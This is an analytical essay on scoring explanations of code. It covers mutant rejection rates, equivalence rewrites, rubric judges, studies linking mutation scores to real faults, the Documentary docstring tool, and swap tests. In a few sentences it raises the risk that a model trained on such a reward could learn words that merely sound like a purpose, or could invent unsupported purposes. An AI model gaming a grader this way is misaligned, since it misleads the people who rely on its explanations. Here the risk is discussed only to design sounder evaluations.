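|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 4 of 4 | no | no | no |
| Paraphrase with the marker | 4 of 4 | no | no | no |
| "Returns the earliest position of the largest value" | 4 of 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| "Returns a position in the list" | 1 of 4 | yes | yes | yes |

The evaluator already has one test of this kind in the equivalent mutant m4, which would otherwise be thrown away. This test is weak, though, because a slightly looser restatement that left out where the loop starts would also be true of m4. The other two programs differ more from the original.

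The evaluator can keep only the sentences that are true of the original and of every rewrite, and calculate the rejection rate from those. Requiring the whole text to be true of every rewrite would be too strict, because an explanation might give the purpose and add that the function scans from left to right, which is true of the original and could help the reader. When only the false sentences are removed, that explanation keeps its full score. The restatement loses every sentence except "Returns `best`", and it loses that one too if the rewrites rename the variables.

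This test has weaknesses too, because the rewrite must be equivalent to the original code and it is easy to make a mistake. If the programmer had kept `>` when reversing the scan, the function would return the last position of the largest value, as m1 does, and the true explanation would fail the test. Only 2.5% of random lists of five numbers from 1 to 100 would expose that mistake.

The evaluator also needs a judge who reads the code, because running the programs cannot help. The original and its rewrites give the same outputs, and the restatement predicts them all correctly. Judges make mistakes, and may make more on unusual code. In *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (2024), a language model suggested the misleading name `largestSmallestIndices` for an unidiomatic Python program. After the program's two helper functions were rewritten in a conventional style, the model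 suggested the accurate `get_sorted_values`.

Each additional rewrite gives the judge another chance to reject a true explanation. In Jin and Chen's plain test on HumanEval, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 26.2% of correct programs. If a judge made errors at that rate independently on each of three rewrites, a true explanation would pass all three only 0.738³, or 40%, of the time. Newer judges may do better, but the evaluator should measure their error rates on rewrites before using this test in a reward.

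Some restatements of the code pass the test even if the judge makes no mistakes. "The sum of the list divided by its length" is true of every program that computes an average, so rewriting the program will never make it false while "the average of the list" stays true. The test removes details specific to one method, but the explanation that remains may still not state the code's purpose.

### Judges with a rubric

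A judge can also check directly whether an explanation gives the code's purpose. *DocAgent* (Yang, Simoulin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes documentation for whole software projects, and its evaluation includes a score for helpfulness. To score well, documentation should go beyond "merely restating code elements" and explain the purpose, the reasons for the design, and when to use the code. GPT-4o scores the summary, the description and the parameters separately from 1 to 5. For each, it receives a rubric, examples of good and bad documentation, and instructions to give its reasons before the score.

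DocAgent's documentation averaged 3.88 with GPT-4o mini as the writer, compared with 2.95 when the same model was simply given the code. Parameter descriptions scored lowest, at 2.71, and are probably the easiest part to write by repeating the parameters' names.

Some evidence suggests that models can apply such a standard to short functions. Orgill and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4, given sample student answers, graded plain-English explanations with 86% accuracy. The best graders in that comparison reached 86% to 88%, including a simple statistical model of the words in the answer. The word-based model's accuracy points to a risk in training, because a writer could learn which words sound like a purpose.

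An invented purpose is the greater danger. "Picks the winning bid, favouring whoever bid first" sounds more helpful than "Returns the earliest position of the largest value", but nothing in `index_of_max` refers to bids. Yang and colleagues' truthfulness score would not catch this because it only checks whether the project components named in the documentation exist. Running the code would not refute it either. A rubric therefore works best as a tie-breaker between texts that have passed the truth check and reject the same mutants. It should penalize any purpose that the code and its surroundings do not support.

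### Code that has no shorter explanation

The main objection to all these countermeasures is that restating is sometimes the best anyone can do. This function looks up a delivery fee:

```python
def fee(zone):
    return {"A": 4, "B": 9, "C": 7}[zone]
```

The explanation "Returns 4 for zone A, 9 for zone B and 7 for zone C" repeats the code, but no shorter rule predicts the fees. "Returns the delivery fee for a zone" gives the purpose but also fits every mutant that changes a fee. Explaining a communication protocol can also require repeating the code. If a program sends a greeting, waits for a reply and then sends a password, another programmer needs to know the order of those steps.

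Length limits and overlap penalties would count against both restatements, but the test with equivalent programs would not. A programmer could replace the lookup table with a chain of conditions, and the list of fees would still be true. The list of protocol steps would also stay true if the evaluator counts messages as part of the program's output, because any equivalent program would then have to send the same messages in the same order.

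The test still cannot show whether a table of results has a pattern. Suppose a function returns 1 for 1, 4 for 2 and 9 for 3. A list of those results is true of every equivalent program, including one that multiplies the number by itself. "Returns the square of a number from 1 to 3" is a better explanation, but only a person or a judge with a rubric could recognize that.

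## Whether explanations that reject more mutants serve readers better

A high rejection rate shows that an explanation rules out many wrong programs, but the explanation may not help readers understand the code better or notice more bugs. No published experiment appears to have compared readers' performance with explanations of different rejection rates. Software testers face the same question about the mutation score, which is useful only if test suites with higher scores find more real faults.

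### Mutation scores and real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. They compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed each fault. Adding that test raised the mutation score in 75% of 480 comparisons. But for 27% of the faults, no exposing test killed any additional mutants. Better mutation operators could have covered some of these, but for 17% of all the faults no suitable operator existed. Most of those involved a wrong algorithm. In one, a programmer had called `getPct`, which returns a percentage, instead of `getCumPct`, which returns a cumulative one. A reader could make the same mistake just as easily, and rule-based mutants would not reveal that an explanation allowed it.

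Among automatically generated suites, those with higher mutation scores also tended to detect more faults. But larger suites kill more mutants and find more faults because they contain more tests, so Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, compared suites of the same size. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection then fell from between 0.35 and 0.75 to between 0.05 and 0.20. The top-scoring tenth of suites still found 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults significantly more often than random suites of the same size did.

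Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, objected to holding size fixed. Developers who want to test more behaviour write more tests, so suite size may be a result of good testing, and fixing it removes part of the effect under study. They also pointed out that the correlation cannot reach 1 when the outcome is simply whether a suite finds a fault. If a share p of the suites find it and mutation scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

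r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is 0.80 when half the suites find the fault and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. Some of the low correlations at fixed size therefore reflect how easy or hard the faults were to find. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, choosing tests first to cover the code and then to kill mutants found more faults than choosing the same number at random.

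The most recent evidence comes from *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), in which 11 language models wrote over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods. Models with higher average mutation scores also found more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, or 0.70 to 0.83 when suites were the same size. These correlations rest on only 13 data points (two of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning), and a normalised version of the score correlated much less with bugs found. Among suites from the same model, the correlation was weak.

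If explanations follow the same pattern, the rejection rate could show which of two models explains code better, but it would be a poor guide to which of one model's explanations is best. A training reward has to rank several explanations by the same model.

### Length

An explanation's length corresponds to a test suite's size. Adding true sentences to an explanation can raise its rejection rate but not lower it, and the extra text may help or hinder readers for other reasons. Longer explanations do not always score higher than shorter ones, though. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), test suites with more lines tended to have lower mutation scores (a correlation of −0.39), perhaps because models write longer suites for harder classes.

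Precision often takes more words, so cutting every explanation to the same length would raise the objection that Chen and colleagues made. Lengthening the vaguer explanation would be fairer. For example, "Returns the list position of a largest value" and "Returns the earliest position of the largest value" both have eight words, but the first rejects three of the four mutants of `index_of_max` and the second rejects all four. If readers of the second answer more questions about ties correctly, the difference cannot be due to length.

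### Documentary

Eghbali and colleagues measured whether more complete documentation is more useful. They call documentation *equivalent* to a piece of code if a given language model can write code that behaves the same way from the documentation and the surrounding code. Their tool, Documentary, produces such documentation for Python functions in the form of docstrings:

1. A model writes the function from its docstring, its name and inputs, and the rest of the file.
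2. The same model compares the new function with the original and describes any differences. If it finds none, it accepts the docstring.
3. Otherwise, it corrects the docstring or adds what was missing, using no more lines than the function has.
4. If five rounds fail, the model deletes claims that match nothing in the original code and tries once more.

Under this definition, whether a docstring counts as equivalent depends on the model and the surrounding code. Even an empty docstring would count if the model could generate the function correctly from the rest of the file. Eghbali and colleagues did not report how often the model succeeded without a docstring, a control that earlier work on round-trip correctness included.

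Documentary was tested with GPT-4.1-nano on 238 functions from 12 projects, using the projects' own tests to check the regenerated code. Its docstrings were equivalent for 53.4% of the functions, compared with 34.0% for docstrings the model wrote in one step. The model was lenient when checking its own docstrings, since only 66.4% of those it accepted led to code that behaved like the original in the tests.

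Eghbali and colleagues tested whether the docstrings conveyed the functions' behaviour by having the model predict 480 outputs from them without access to the code.

| Docstring | Outputs predicted correctly | Tests with every output correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% | 41.5% |
| Written by the model in one step | 70.2% | 54.9% |
| Documentary | 74.2% | 60.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement in accuracy as 12.8% to 24.5%, which does not match these results. Documentary's advantage was 15.9 percentage points over the original docstrings but only 4.0 points, or 19 outputs, over the one-step docstrings. Most of the gain therefore came from having a model write the docstring at all. Some of the original functions may have had no docstring, since 53% of the functions in the first experiment had none. But the 4.0 points may understate what equivalence adds, because the researchers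 used a one-step docstring wherever Documentary failed.

Length could explain part of the gain, because Eghbali and colleagues did not compare docstrings of equal length. When they varied the length limit in the regeneration experiment, a limit equal to the function's number of lines worked better than limits two or three times as high. But even that limit left room for a docstring to restate the code line by line.

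In one of their examples, a function reads a list of permitted web addresses from a setting, splits it at the commas and stores the result as a tuple, a Python sequence that cannot be changed. If the setting is missing, it stores an empty tuple. Documentary's docstring reads like a restatement of the code, repeating these steps in order, and the model used it to correctly predict an empty tuple. With the other two docstrings, the model predicted an empty list, which Python treats as a different value. Documentary's docstring also says that an empty tuple allows all addresses, which nothing in the function's code supports. The prediction did not depend on that claim, so the test could not detect that it was unsupported.

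Even a docstring that copied the code would have scored close to 100%, because the experiment used only outputs that the model could predict from the code.

They also ran a study with 11 people, most of them master's graduates, who each changed six unfamiliar functions. Three functions had their original docstrings and three had Documentary's. Participants could read the code of all six functions.

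| Measure | Original | Documentary | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help in understanding (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 3.76 | 0.0004 |
| Help in modifying (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 2.85 | 0.04 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.30 | 0.07 |
| Difficulty (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 2.82 | 0.21 |
| Total time in minutes | 6.48 | 6.48 | 1.00 |

People rated Documentary's docstrings more helpful but were no faster with them, and the differences in confidence and difficulty were not statistically significant. The p-values are also calculated as if each person's six ratings were independent. Each function came with a test that could check the change, but the paper does not report how many changes were correct. The ratings show that people liked the docstrings, but people might also like a docstring that is plausible and false.

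### Swapping the explanations of a program and its mutant

Before testing a score on readers, an evaluator can check it on explanations whose correct ranking is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this for measures of whether a language model's explanations reflect its reasoning. They created pairs of models that gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, they could edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both should say no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but the explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful only to the first model.

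*Causal diagnosticity* is the share of such pairs in which a measure gives the faithful explanation a strictly higher score. Guessing would give 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on four tasks with two models, and none beat 0.5 in every case. One measure replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes. On the fact-checking task with one model, it scored 0.008 when it gave only yes-or-no results and 0.824 when it used the change in the model's probabilities. Yes-or-no results often tie, and a tie counts as a failure, so a value near zero does not mean the measure scores unfaithful explanations higher.

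The edits were also unreliable. In a task about capitals and other cities, the edited models assigned a lower probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one more than half the time. With code, an evaluator can verify each pair by running the programs. For example, "Returns the earliest position of the largest value" is false of m1, and "Returns the last position of the largest value" is false of the original.

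The matching test for code explanations is to score both explanations against both programs. Let p₁ and p₂ be the programs, e₁ and e₂ their true explanations, and S(p, e) the score of explanation e for program p. The swap gain is

G = [S(p₁, e₁) − S(p₁, e₂)] + [S(p₂, e₂) − S(p₂, e₁)]

Any fixed bonus the score adds for an explanation's length or style cancels out, because each explanation appears once as true and once as false. The table gives the results with m2, m3 and m5 as the mutants for both programs.

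| Scoring method | Original, "earliest" | Original, "last" | m1, "earliest" | m1, "last" | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate without a truth check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Truth check × rejection rate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, with a judge who assumes that ties go to the earliest position | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The judge in the last row gets the original right, so only the swap exposes the mistake. A real judge would fall somewhere between the last two rows. If errors are independent and occur at the rates Jin and Chen measured for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on HumanEval, the true explanation passes the truth check and the false one fails it in about 72% of comparisons. In about 26%, both fail and score zero. An evaluator should therefore report ties separately from reversals, in which the false explanation scores higher.

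The swap test cannot show whether a score rewards specificity, because a vague explanation that is true of both programs cannot form a pair. To test for specificity, the evaluator needs pairs of true explanations in which one implies the other, such as the two eight-word explanations above. The swap test also does not detect a preference for restatements, because an accurate restatement of either program is false of the other and so can also form a pair.

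### Whether people catch more errors

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment with people, in which 86 Python programmers judged whether generated assertions were correct and complete. Explanations in ordinary language did not make their judgements more accurate overall. Low-quality explanations could make them less accurate (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037) while making the programmers more confident. That odds ratio would reduce an accuracy of 60% to about 47%.

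The explanations described assertions, not whole programs, and low quality is not the same as a low rejection rate. The result still suggests that preventing bad explanations may matter more than making good ones more precise. In an experiment on recognising activities in videos, reported in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people worked faster and made fewer errors when an AI system's answers came with accurate explanations, but did worse with inaccurate explanations than with none. Both results support checking whether an explanation is true before checking how specific it is.

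Readers' preferences are a weaker guide to which explanations serve them better. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a study in which students preferred summaries to line-by-line explanations, but the study measured students' ratings, not whether they caught errors. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), a study of business users, suggests that representations other than ordinary language may help people evaluate code more reliably.

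Specific explanations could help readers because they are easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that when someone uses an AI system's advice to make a single decision, whether the explanation lets them verify the advice matters more than whether it is faithful. A programmer can check "Returns the earliest position of the largest value" by running the function on 7, 7, but "Returns a position in the list" would pass that check whichever position the function returned.

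Researchers could test this directly by giving programmers a task description, a function that may contain a bug, and one of two true explanations of equal length but different rejection rates. The programmers would judge whether the function is correct, and the researchers would record their accuracy, confidence and time. The researchers should choose the bugs independently of the mutants, because otherwise the experiment would favor the more specific explanation. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% with 80% power would take about 356 verdicts for each explanation type, and more if each person gave several. The Documentary study had 33 tasks in each condition, so it would probably have missed an improvement of that size even if the researchers had reported accuracy.
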